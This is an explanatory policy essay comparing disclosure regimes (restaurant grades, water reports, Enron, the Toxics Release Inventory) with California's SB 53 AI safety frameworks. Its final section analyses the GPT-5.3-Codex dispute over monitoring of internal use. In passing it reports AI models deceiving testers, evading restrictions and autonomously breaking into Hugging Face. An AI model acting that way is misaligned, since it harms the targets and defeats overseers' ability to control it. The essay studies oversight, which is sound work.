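In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that there was a decline relative to central and northern California, but agree that it is insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them, and spillovers would not easily explain why cases were falling before 1998.

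The outbreak seems the better explanation, but grades may still affect health. Few people go to hospital with food poisoning, and one outbreak can dominate a year's figures. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version of their reanalysis that the improved methods could miss even a substantial effect.

The higher scores are harder to interpret without the hospital result. The Transparency Policy Project, a Harvard group that Fung, Graham and Weil directed, reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. It also cites Ho's research on grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. The revenue finding has held up better, since Ho and colleagues did not re-examine it and offer no evidence against it. Diners apparently use a grade when they see one while choosing where to eat, as Fung and colleagues predicted.

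A later experiment in San Francisco supports this. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when the review site Yelp posted the city's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to better ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages cut intentions by a further 9%, and those restaurants became less likely to receive a second warning. The information was the same in both cases, so how people came across it mattered.

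### Drinking-water reports that changed the suppliers

In 1996 Congress required local water suppliers to give their customers an annual report on the contaminants in their water and any legal limits the supplier had broken. The first reports covered 1998. Suppliers serving 10,000 or more people had to mail the report to customers, while smaller ones could publish it or provide it on request.

*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) used this difference to study 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003. Requiring larger suppliers to mail reports cut their violations by 30% to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. These suppliers had previously broken the rules about once every two years, so they had room to improve.

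A national follow-up gives a similar overall result but suggests a different cause. In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) found that disclosure reduced health violations by about 33%, and that the reduction lasted at least four years. Mailing the report or posting it online made little reliable difference beyond the basic duty to disclose. Customers' income, race and politics also made little reliable difference, although one would expect some communities to complain more effectively than others.

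Customers can hardly switch to another water company, so competition is an unlikely cause. Bennear and Olmstead favoured political pressure in an earlier commentary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from writing the reports, because suppliers already had to report violations to the state. The national results suggest otherwise, and Baker and colleagues now consider learning and better internal procedures the most likely explanation. They had no data on what suppliers did internally, so this remains a guess. Perhaps managers whose names were on the reports began to worry about violations that had concerned only the technicians.

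Some of the improvement may not be real. Suppliers test their own water, and earlier research found that some sampled strategically to avoid a violation. Baker and colleagues could not check for strategic sampling nationally. They looked for evidence that suppliers were adding more disinfectant to kill microbes and breaking the limits on its by-products, which may cause cancer, but found none. The federal data are also incomplete, since auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations.

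### Why companies might improve when nobody reads

The water results fit a broader pattern. In *Disclosure*, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) reviewed research on mandatory disclosure and found that it often has little effect on the people who receive the information but a significant effect on those who provide it. They call one cause the "telltale heart effect", in which a company that knows its own faults may overestimate how closely others are looking. The name comes from Edgar Allan Poe's story of a murderer who imagines that others can hear his victim's heart beating.

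This is a good answer to the claim that disclosure fails because nobody reads it, but the effect can also be harmful. Loewenstein and colleagues warn that a doctor who has disclosed a financial conflict of interest may feel freer to act on it, because the patient has been told. An AI developer might similarly treat a published warning about a model as permission to release the model.

Even a few informed readers can strengthen the effect. US law requires employers to tell workers about hazardous chemicals. The rule appears to have changed employers' decisions more than workers', and it had more impact where a union could interpret the information. Loewenstein and colleagues also argue that, however motivated the company is, requiring a disclosure nobody can verify does nothing to close the gap in knowledge between the company and everyone else.

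### Nutrition labels and the cost of testing

Ben-Shahar and Schneider regard nutrition labels as a relative success. Makers of low-fat salad dressing already advertised their low fat content before labels became compulsory. The mandate forced the fattiest brands to disclose their fat content too, and sales of those brands fell. Other trends may explain part of the fall, and people who cut down on one fatty food tended to eat more of another. Even so, many shoppers can clearly use a number on a packet.

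Consumers cannot tell whether the numbers on a food label are true. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, according to Shen and colleagues. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

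Both agencies employ many scientists who can measure vitamin content, but they found it too expensive to keep checking so many products, so the enforcement gap remained. Competitors sometimes do the checking instead. The juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over how it described a pomegranate drink, while federal officials were investigating POM's own health claims. A rival AI developer would have a similar motive to expose a false safety claim, and more skill than most outsiders.

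California would have far fewer products to check than the FDA does. Only a few companies release frontier models, so even a small testing programme could cover most of the models. But each test would be harder, because laboratories have standard methods for measuring vitamin C and no comparable method for deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### How far the criticism applies to AI safety frameworks

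The finding that almost nobody reads disclosures matters much less for SB 53 than for a software licence. Only about a dozen safety frameworks exist, and Zhu and the researchers at SaferAI have read them line by line. The law does not depend on consumers studying a developer's threshold for biological risk before they choose a chatbot. A researcher who spots a broken promise can tell everyone, so the effect can go beyond the single sale a seller loses when a shopper spots a bad clause in a licence. Specialists also understand the text far better than patients understand a consent form, but they usually lack the internal test results and records they would need to judge it.

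Ben-Shahar and Schneider's account of why lawmakers like disclosure fits SB 53 fairly well. Legislators dropped independent audits and kept the published documents, which cost the state very little. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also warn that disclosure can displace better regulation. That has not happened so far in California, where the governor announced recommendations for mandatory independent oversight within a year of the law taking effect.

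The comparison with restaurants is less encouraging because a county inspector who has been in the kitchen decides the grade, while AI companies write their own safety frameworks. If restaurants could grade themselves, nearly all would display an A, and diners would soon ignore the grades. Giving each AI developer a letter grade based on its framework would make the information easier to use but no more reliable.

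Water suppliers are closer to AI developers because they also test themselves. But federal rules limit about 90 contaminants and require suppliers to monitor for them, so suppliers have to clean their water, or cheat, to get a good report. An AI developer that wants a better record of keeping its promises can rewrite them, as xAI did when it replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a general statement. Embarrassment may still make developers more careful, but it is likely to work better when they cannot choose what counts as a failure.

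A closer equivalent to the water reports would be a rule requiring every developer to run the same short list of safety tests in the same way and publish the results. Cal OES would not need an expert to read each result, but experts would still have to choose the tests, replace them as models improved, and repeat some of them to catch developers who cheated.

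## Enron and the Toxics Release Inventory: outsiders who read the disclosures

Even if a regulator cannot judge a disclosure, someone outside government may read it and raise the alarm. At Enron, the Houston energy company that collapsed in 2001, an investor and two reporters found warning signs in public filings that SEC staff had not reviewed. They were right, but the company took more than a year to fail, and shareholders lost billions of dollars. Investors reacted faster to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of factory pollution. Share prices of the companies in it fell on the day the first figures came out, but the factories reported those figures themselves, and some were unreliable.

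### The annual reports that SEC staff did not review

The SEC's staff reviewed Enron's annual reports for 1991, 1995, 1996 and 1997, but not those for 1998, 1999 or 2000, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002). They finished the last of these reviews, of the 1997 report, in February 1999. In August 2001, after critical press coverage, they marked Enron's next annual report for review, but Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December, before the report was due.

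The SEC aimed to review every company at least once every three years but fell far short. In fiscal year 2001, it fully reviewed at least the accounts in only about 16% of reports. The division responsible for these reviews had about 330 people for more than 17,000 companies, and it gave priority to companies selling shares to the public for the first time.

The SEC did not miss its three-year goal with Enron, however, because it counted from the end of the previous review, so the next was not due until 2002. The three-year requirement that Congress imposed that year in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act therefore looks like a rather weak response, since it alone would not have brought Enron's review forward. The Act also required the SEC to consider a company's size and share-price volatility when scheduling reviews, which might have helped because Enron was the seventh-largest company in the country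 by revenue.

An earlier review might not have exposed the fraud either. SEC staff checked whether a report was complete and comprehensible, not whether its numbers were true. Enron's accounts were already inaccurate in 1997, but the staff's 15 comments on that year's report had almost nothing to do with the later scandal. Staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs thought that the 2000 report would probably have prompted better questions. But Enron didn't file that report until April 2001, when a review would probably have done little more than hasten the collapse.

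The SEC had also consulted its accounting experts on one important decision about Enron, but then failed to follow it up. In 1991 Enron asked to use mark-to-market accounting for its gas trading, which meant recording the expected profit on a long contract as soon as it signed the deal. If Enron expected a ten-year contract to earn $10 million a year, it could report about $67 million at signing, the value of those profits discounted at 8% a year, before receiving any cash. If its managers forecast $12 million a year instead, they could report about $81 million.

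The SEC's accountants exchanged at least eight letters with Enron over several months. Enron assured them that its estimates would not depend significantly on "subjective elements", and in January 1992 the accountants agreed not to object. The SEC had no procedure for checking afterwards whether Enron's assurance was true.

### What a reporter and a short seller found

In September 2000 Jonathan Weil, a reporter for the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, worked out how much of the energy traders' profits came from estimates of what their trading contracts were worth. One method was to compare the value of a company's contracts at the end of consecutive quarters. In the second quarter of 2000, Enron had recorded $747 million in gains it had not yet received in cash. Its earnings before interest and tax were $609 million, so without those gains it would have lost $138 million.

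A friend mentioned the article to Jim Chanos, who ran Kynikos Associates, an investment firm that specialised in short selling. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and profits if it can buy them back for less. In testimony printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lessons Learned from Enron's Collapse*, Chanos said his firm began with Enron's 1999 annual report. Enron was earning about 7% a year before tax on its capital, but Chanos estimated that the capital cost closer to 9%. On that estimate, Enron was losing about $2 a year for every $100 of capital while reporting a profit.

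Kynikos started shorting Enron's stock in November 2000. None of its investment staff was a lawyer or certified accountant, and none had dealt with Enron directly. A skilled reader could therefore conclude from public information that the shares were overpriced.

Chanos tipped off Bethany McLean, a reporter at *Fortune*, in February 2001, according to Sherman's *Enron*. In *Is Enron overpriced?*, published the following month, McLean (2001) asked how the company made its money. Enron's shares cost about 55 times its annual earnings, more than twice the ratio for the wider market. In the first nine months of 2000, its operations had generated only $100 million in cash, and even that depended on $410 million in tax breaks from employees' share options. Its debt had risen from 39% to 50% of its capital.

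Enron dismissed its critics as ignorant and blamed short sellers for talking down its shares, but the argument about its cash was harder to dismiss. Managers could raise reported profits by changing a forecast, but they could not create cash as easily, and a reader could compare profits with cash without knowing anything about gas trading.

### What the filings left out

The most important clue was in the notes to Enron's accounts, which described deals with companies run by "a senior officer of Enron". Readers could identify the officer as Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, only from a separate document sent to shareholders. Chanos's team read the notes repeatedly but could not work out how the deals affected Enron's finances.

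In one deal, Enron sold unused fibre-optic cable for $100 million and reported a profit of $67 million. A reader of the filing could work out that Enron had valued the cable at about $33 million, and could suspect the deal because the buyer had paid three times as much. But the filing did not explain the price. Only Enron's internal records could show that it had promised to cover the buyer's investors if the cable lost value, and had therefore kept the risk while recording a profit.

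After the collapse, McLean (2001) recalled in *Why Enron Went Bust* that she had asked Fastow about the partnerships in February 2001 and he had told her the details were confidential. Her March article did not mention the partnerships. According to Roush (2016), she did not yet suspect fraud.

Warnings also had less effect because the professionals paid to study Enron had reasons to ignore them. In early 2001 Kynikos invited Wall Street analysts to discuss the company, and many conceded that they could not analyse it. Their employers were earning investment-banking fees from Enron. When the scandal broke in October, all 15 analysts at major firms who covered Enron were recommending its shares. Ten were still recommending them three weeks later, after Enron had admitted that more than four years of its accounts were wrong.

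Some investors read Enron's disclosures carefully and protected themselves without warning anyone else. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs reports that TIAA-CREF, which manages pensions, kept Enron out of its actively managed portfolio as early as 1998 because of the company's many off-balance-sheet entities. A short seller has more reason to speak up, because it makes money when other investors come to agree with it.

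Enron's shares fell from about $80 at the start of 2001 to the low 40s by mid-August, when its chief executive, Jeff Skilling, resigned. His resignation and the press reports prompted SEC staff in Fort Worth to open an informal inquiry. In October the *Wall Street Journal* uncovered details of Fastow's partnerships, about 18 months after the partnerships first appeared in an annual report. Enron went bankrupt 14 months after Weil's article and nine months after McLean's. The outsiders eventually alerted the regulator, but too late to protect the investors who had kept their shares.

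### Who usually uncovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the problem. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's management or board.

| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of the 152 cases |
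|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Reporters | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | about 10% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |

Industry regulators oversee businesses such as drug companies or power stations, so they were not looking for accounting fraud, but they and employees often came across it while doing other work. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the reporters' share rose to 24% and the SEC's fell to 6%. Dyck and colleagues credited Weil's newspaper with exposing Enron, not Sherron Watkins, the executive who became famous as its whistleblower.

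Rewards seem to explain part of the pattern. A reporter who exposed a company's fraud was more likely to get a better job than a colleague at the same publication. But among employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such claims are common in healthcare, where employees uncovered 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. SB 53 offers AI whistleblowers no such reward.

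The study covers only frauds that somebody discovered, and almost all the lawsuits were settled without an admission of guilt. A reporter may also have had a secret tip from an employee. Even so, no single group can be relied on to find fraud, including the official experts. But official watchdogs can improve. After Enron and a new standard that gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, auditors' share of cases rose from 6% to 24%, and the SEC's rose from 5% to 10%.

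### What factories report about toxic chemicals

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, after a deadly disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India. Factories that have at least ten full-time employees and make or use more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report each year how many pounds of it they release or send away as waste. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. The inventory sets no limit on what a factory may release. According to The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012), Congress hoped that neighbours, consumers and environmental activists would use the information to put pressure on polluters.

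The EPA released the first figures in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that newspapers were more likely to write about a company the more pollution it reported. It also found that on the first day, companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million more in stock value than movements in the wider market would predict. For a company worth $1 billion, this would be a fall of only 0.4%, but it shows that investors had learned something. They presumably already knew that chemical plants pollute, but not how much each one did.

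Konar and Cohen (1997) found in *Information As Regulation* that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industry. They concluded that financial markets may give companies a strong incentive to pollute less. The result fits that explanation, but the worst surprises in the disclosures may also have attracted regulators, neighbours and campaigners, who could have pressed for the same cuts.

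Later evidence suggests that investors were not the only cause. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied thousands of plants after the EPA added chemicals to the list. Plants owned by private firms, which have no public share price to protect, improved faster than others. Plants close to their company's headquarters also improved faster, perhaps because senior managers cared more about their reputation where they lived.

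Residents also seem to have learned from the inventory. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland describe how the EPA extended it to more heavily polluting industries in 1998, with the new figures becoming public in 2000. Sanders used house prices to show that the additional figures changed people's beliefs about local pollution, although earlier research had found that households did not respond to the inventory.

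### Why reported pollution fell faster than pollution

By the early 2000s, factories were reporting releases more than 40% lower than when the inventory began. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* notes that people commonly credited the inventory with the reductions. The inventory became one of the most admired disclosure laws in the country, and many states copied or extended it.

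But the law does not require factories to measure their emissions, and those without measurements can estimate. Suppose a factory uses a million pounds of solvent a year and assumes that 2% evaporates, so it reports a release of 20,000 pounds. The next year it uses the same amount of solvent but adopts a formula that puts the loss at 1.2%, so it reports 12,000 pounds. Its reported pollution has fallen by 40%, though its actual emissions have not changed. The new formula might well be more accurate, in which case the drop corrects an earlier overestimate.

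In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the emissions that factories reported to the Toxics Release Inventory with readings from the EPA's air monitors. When factories reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show a similar drop. De Marchi and Hamilton also checked the first digits of the reported numbers against Benford's law, a pattern found in many naturally varied sets of numbers, in which about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. The monitor readings roughly followed this pattern, but factories' reports for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that those reports were inaccurate. The test cannot distinguish lying from careless estimation.

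The reporting threshold can also make pollution disappear from the total. For most chemicals, a factory that processes 25,000 pounds or less in a year does not have to report its releases. If it cuts the amount it processes from 26,000 pounds to 24,000, its entire release drops out of the inventory, even though its pollution may have fallen by only 8%. The same happens if it switches to a chemical that is not on the list, whether or not the substitute is safer.

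Adding up pounds also ignores how poisonous each chemical is. A company can reduce its total by cutting a heavy but relatively mild pollutant and leaving a more dangerous one alone. Doshi and colleagues found that large firms reduced their overall emissions but did not significantly reduce the particularly harmful ones. Some of the real improvement probably came from other pollution rules that became stricter over the same period. The inventory probably reduced pollution, but by less than the headline figures imply.

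### What outside readers need, and whether AI disclosures provide it

Reporters could use the inventory because every factory gave its releases in pounds, which let anyone compare and rank them. Enron's business was far harder to understand, but McLean could still compare its 7% return on capital with the similar return on much safer government bonds. AI safety frameworks mostly don't provide comparable numbers, because developers choose their own tests and thresholds. A common measure would help, although, as with the inventory, companies may improve their numbers without reducing the danger.

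Outsiders must also gain something from reading the disclosures. Chanos's clients made money from Enron's fall, and reporters can build careers on a major scandal. AI safety disclosures offer some of these rewards, since a broken promise by a famous AI company makes a good story and researchers can publish what they find. The financial reward is less dependable. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so a short seller who found a flaw in its safety framework could bet against the company. But the bet pays only if other investors care about the flaw, and they may not, since a developer that skips a safety test may earn more by releasing its model sooner.

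Readers also need an independent way to check the company's claims. Air monitors provided one for some chemicals, and Enron's readers could partly check its profits by comparing them with its cash. Outsiders can check AI disclosures this way only for models they can use. Incident reports would also let readers compare a developer's claims with what later went wrong, but California keeps those reports confidential.

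Disclosures that make a company look bad need less checking than those that make it look good. Investors could reasonably believe a factory's high pollution figure without visiting the plant, because the factory had little reason to exaggerate it. They had more reason to doubt a sudden improvement. The same reasoning applies to AI developers' disclosures. If a company admits that its model tried to deceive its testers, the admission is probably true, but a claim that a new safeguard solved the problem needs evidence.

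Finally, somebody who learns the truth must be able to act on it. Enron's investors could sell their shares, and its lenders could demand their money. In November 2001 a cut in Enron's credit rating made almost $4 billion of debt due immediately, and the company could not pay it. Investors could also sell shares in polluting companies, and neighbours could complain to factories and local politicians. AI disclosures partly meet this condition. Business customers can switch to another developer, and legislators can change the law, but a member of the public who fears a catastrophe has no direct way to stop a release. California's Attorney General can seek a fine if an outsider shows that a large developer broke its own framework, but cannot seek one merely because the framework was weak.

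## The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex and the role of watchdogs

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit AI watchdog, publicly accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The group relied on documents OpenAI had published, which supported much of the accusation. The rest depended on what the model could do, and outsiders had no good way to establish that.

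### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers several kinds of dangerous ability, including cybersecurity, and sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". A model is High in cybersecurity if it can automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important software flaws. For a High model, the framework requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use the model, and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research.

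OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, because the company could not rule out that the model was that capable. It also describes how OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of the model. This monitoring was asynchronous, so it reviewed the model's actions afterwards and could not stop them. OpenAI acknowledged that this fell short of what it would need for a "Safeguards Report" on internal use, which is the company's internal case that a model's safeguards are good enough.

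OpenAI denied breaking the law, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It argued that the misalignment safeguards apply only when a model has both High cybersecurity ability and long-range autonomy, meaning that it can carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a later version.

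The Midas Project has the better reading. The phrase OpenAI relies on, "in conjunction with", appears in the framework's column describing the risk. The column listing the required safeguards contains no such condition. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" as an argument OpenAI can make that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. This suggests that the company should make that argument in a safeguards report, rather than use it to claim that no report is needed.

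OpenAI's reading has some basis, though. The only misalignment risk that the framework describes for a High cybersecurity model involves long-range autonomy, so OpenAI may well have meant the safeguard to depend on such autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, long before the dispute, interpreted the safeguard as the Midas Project later did, but qualified its interpretation with "probably". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, saw no ambiguity.

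### What outsiders could find out

| Question | What OpenAI had published | What only OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI treat the model as High? | Yes | The full evidence behind the decision |
| Did its staff use the model on a large scale? | It monitored all internal Codex use through its standard tools | How many people used it, and for what |
| Were the misalignment safeguards adequate? | Its monitoring was not adequate for a safeguards report | What other protections it had, and how well they worked |
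| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | No, according to indirect tests and staff judgement | The detailed results and any internal disagreement |

The disputed safeguard applies to OpenAI's internal use of the model, so a customer could have tested GPT-5.3-Codex for months without learning whether OpenAI had kept its promise. The Midas Project had a case mainly because OpenAI had included a paragraph candidly describing the limits of its monitoring. Without that paragraph, outsiders would have had much less evidence.

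Autonomy was the hardest question. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out on a computer's command line. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's system card also includes evidence that supports the Midas Project. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making new discoveries after tens of hours of work on difficult cybersecurity tasks. This gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's confidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but it doesn't prove that the model met OpenAI's definition, which requires being able to complete something like a whole cyberattack by itself.

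### How the matter stands

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has since announced no decision on the accusation. The formal investigation it later made public concerned a different event, the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued OpenAI in November over its handling of such incidents, but the lawsuit has not resolved whether OpenAI violated its framework in February.

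OpenAI's defence is less useful for its newer models. The models that broke into Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). Their autonomy doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

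### How a published promise becomes enforceable

Without SB 53, a state that objected to OpenAI's safeguards would probably have to prove they were unreasonably weak, with experts testifying on both sides. Under the Act, the state can compare what the company promised with what it did, which suits a state with many lawyers but few AI specialists.

How much technical expertise California needs for the comparison depends on what one disputed sentence in OpenAI's promise means. If High cybersecurity ability alone triggers the safeguards, a lawyer could make most of the case against OpenAI from the system card. If long-range autonomy is also required, the state would have to prove that the model had an ability that OpenAI itself could not measure reliably.

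Promises that depend on a model's abilities also give the company a reason to underestimate those abilities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe Anthropic gave in to this pressure. The remark appears in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's evidence and takes its side.

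A numerical limit makes a promise easier to check, but the company can still dispute whether the limit applies. A week after xAI adopted its 50% limit on the MASK benchmark in August 2025, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Gallagher reports that xAI considered the limit irrelevant to a coding model. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a company could make the same argument in court today.

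In an example from Google, the unknown fact was which model was running. Google's framework promised new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini model, which then scored 84.6% on a public reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along, but only Google knew for certain.

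### Vague promises and second frameworks

The state's comparison cannot work if the promise is too vague to break. OpenAI's undated *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company not to release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so the state would struggle to prove a breach. The framework also describes most of its risk tiers for loss of control, the risk closest to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, as "exploratory".

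This matters because OpenAI now names the *Frontier Governance Framework*, rather than the *Preparedness Framework*, as its framework under SB 53. If that was already true in February, the Midas Project compared OpenAI's conduct with the wrong document, at least for the duty to follow a framework. OpenAI's defence in February, as reported, did not include this argument. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still cover false claims in the *Preparedness Framework*, but the Act exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, which might well include an honest mistake about an ambiguous sentence.

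Anthropic has also separated its legal duties from its more detailed policy. Gallagher notes that the company's compliance document, published just before SB 53 took effect, defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. A company may keep two documents for an innocent reason, such as wanting to experiment with safety practices without risking a fine each time it changes them. But the state can then enforce only the less detailed document, which weakens the case for relying on published promises.

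Developers can also rewrite a promise they would otherwise break. OpenAI could have added its condition about autonomy to the framework before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, then published the change and a justification within 30 days. Its safeguards would have been the same, but the accusation would have largely disappeared. Johnston told Nolan that the alleged breach was "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

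The policy analyst Dean Ball considers this flexibility arguably a strength because the technology is changing so fast. Rapid change is a good reason to let companies revise their frameworks, but it does not justify giving an explanation only when releasing the model it is meant to excuse. At the very least, a developer should have to announce a new interpretation before relying on it.

### Whether a $1 million fine deters anyone

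The sum for a false claim also works for a broken promise: a developer that cares only about money compares its gain with the expected fine. Suppose that proper monitoring of internal use would delay a model by three weeks and cost $20 million in lost profit and engineering time. If the state has a one-in-four chance of detecting and proving the breach, the expected cost of SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is:

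0.25 × $1 million = $250,000

The developer therefore saves $20 million at an expected cost of $250,000. At those odds, a fine would have to exceed $80 million to deter it.

The $20 million is hypothetical, but the gap is so wide that the exact figure hardly matters. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said stronger security for testing and training its models took "substantial engineering work". Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

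The way a court counts violations could reverse the result. If the court treated each of 90 days without the safeguard as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $90 million and the expected fine would be $22.5 million, slightly more than the gain. The Act does not specify how to count violations, so a developer cannot be sure that its fine would be limited to $1 million.

Reputation may matter more than the fine. In the example, the developer would keep its promise if exposure cost it at least another $79 million in lost business, about 0.4% of $20 billion. Large customers who depend on a developer's safety claims could easily withdraw that much business, but only if they notice the breach and care about it. Lost business is also a less precise penalty than a fine, because a false accusation can cause it too.

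A breach can also lead to lawsuits under other laws. The state's November case against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, and seeks damages and a court order, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). Shareholders in a listed developer might also sue if its safety claims misled them.

In a lawsuit, the other side can demand internal documents. For GPT-5.3-Codex, these would include OpenAI's test results and the reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that recommends whether safeguards are sufficient. Executives may well fear having their staff's doubts published more than a $1 million fine. But getting the documents can be slow. In its November complaint, the state alleged that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog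 posts and some redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI told reporters that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

### Who reads the documents

The Midas Project runs a public log called Watchtower, which records changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent breaches of them. Zhu found that companies' own announcements could not replace this kind of routine comparison of old and new texts. In February 2025, the group graded companies on the safety promises they had made at the Seoul summit. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

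Other groups, including SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, publish scorecards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes one called the AI Safety Index. Scorecards save readers from studying a dozen frameworks, and a company may want to avoid ranking last. But the scores depend heavily on what each group measures, as SaferAI and AI Lab Watch showed when they gave Meta very different scores.

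Reporters and legislators caught simpler failures in 2025. In March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. Reporters noticed, and Google published a short one about three weeks later. This was before any US state could fine Google for the omission, but too late to inform the model's first users. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Neither the reporters nor the parliamentarians needed technical training to see that a document was missing.

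Watchdogs are not neutral. The Midas Project says its work includes advocacy and efforts to "counter corporate propaganda", and on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Johnston has discussed borrowing tactics from animal rights campaigns. A group like this gains attention by finding violations, so it may read an ambiguous promise uncharitably. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, that bias did limited damage because anyone could check the group's quotations against OpenAI's documents.

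Funding is another weakness, since the watchdogs are mostly small nonprofits that depend on donors. The Future of Life Institute is much richer, largely because of a 2021 cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. SaferAI accepted work helping G42 write its framework and later rated it. Groups that avoid such work keep their independence but usually have access only to public information.

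Criticising a large company can also take up a watchdog's time and money. OpenAI has subpoenaed several nonprofit critics, including the Midas Project, an experience Johnston discussed on the podcast. A company may have legitimate reasons to seek documents for a lawsuit, but responding takes a much larger share of a small group's time than of OpenAI's. California relies on these groups to notice broken promises, yet SB 53 doesn't fund them or give them a right to see internal records.

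### What employees may report

Employees can see company records that watchdogs cannot. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague who also works on these risks and can investigate. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

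These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. At OpenAI, the protections would probably cover someone who designed the monitoring for GPT-5.3-Codex, but not a software engineer who used the model every day and saw it evade its restrictions.

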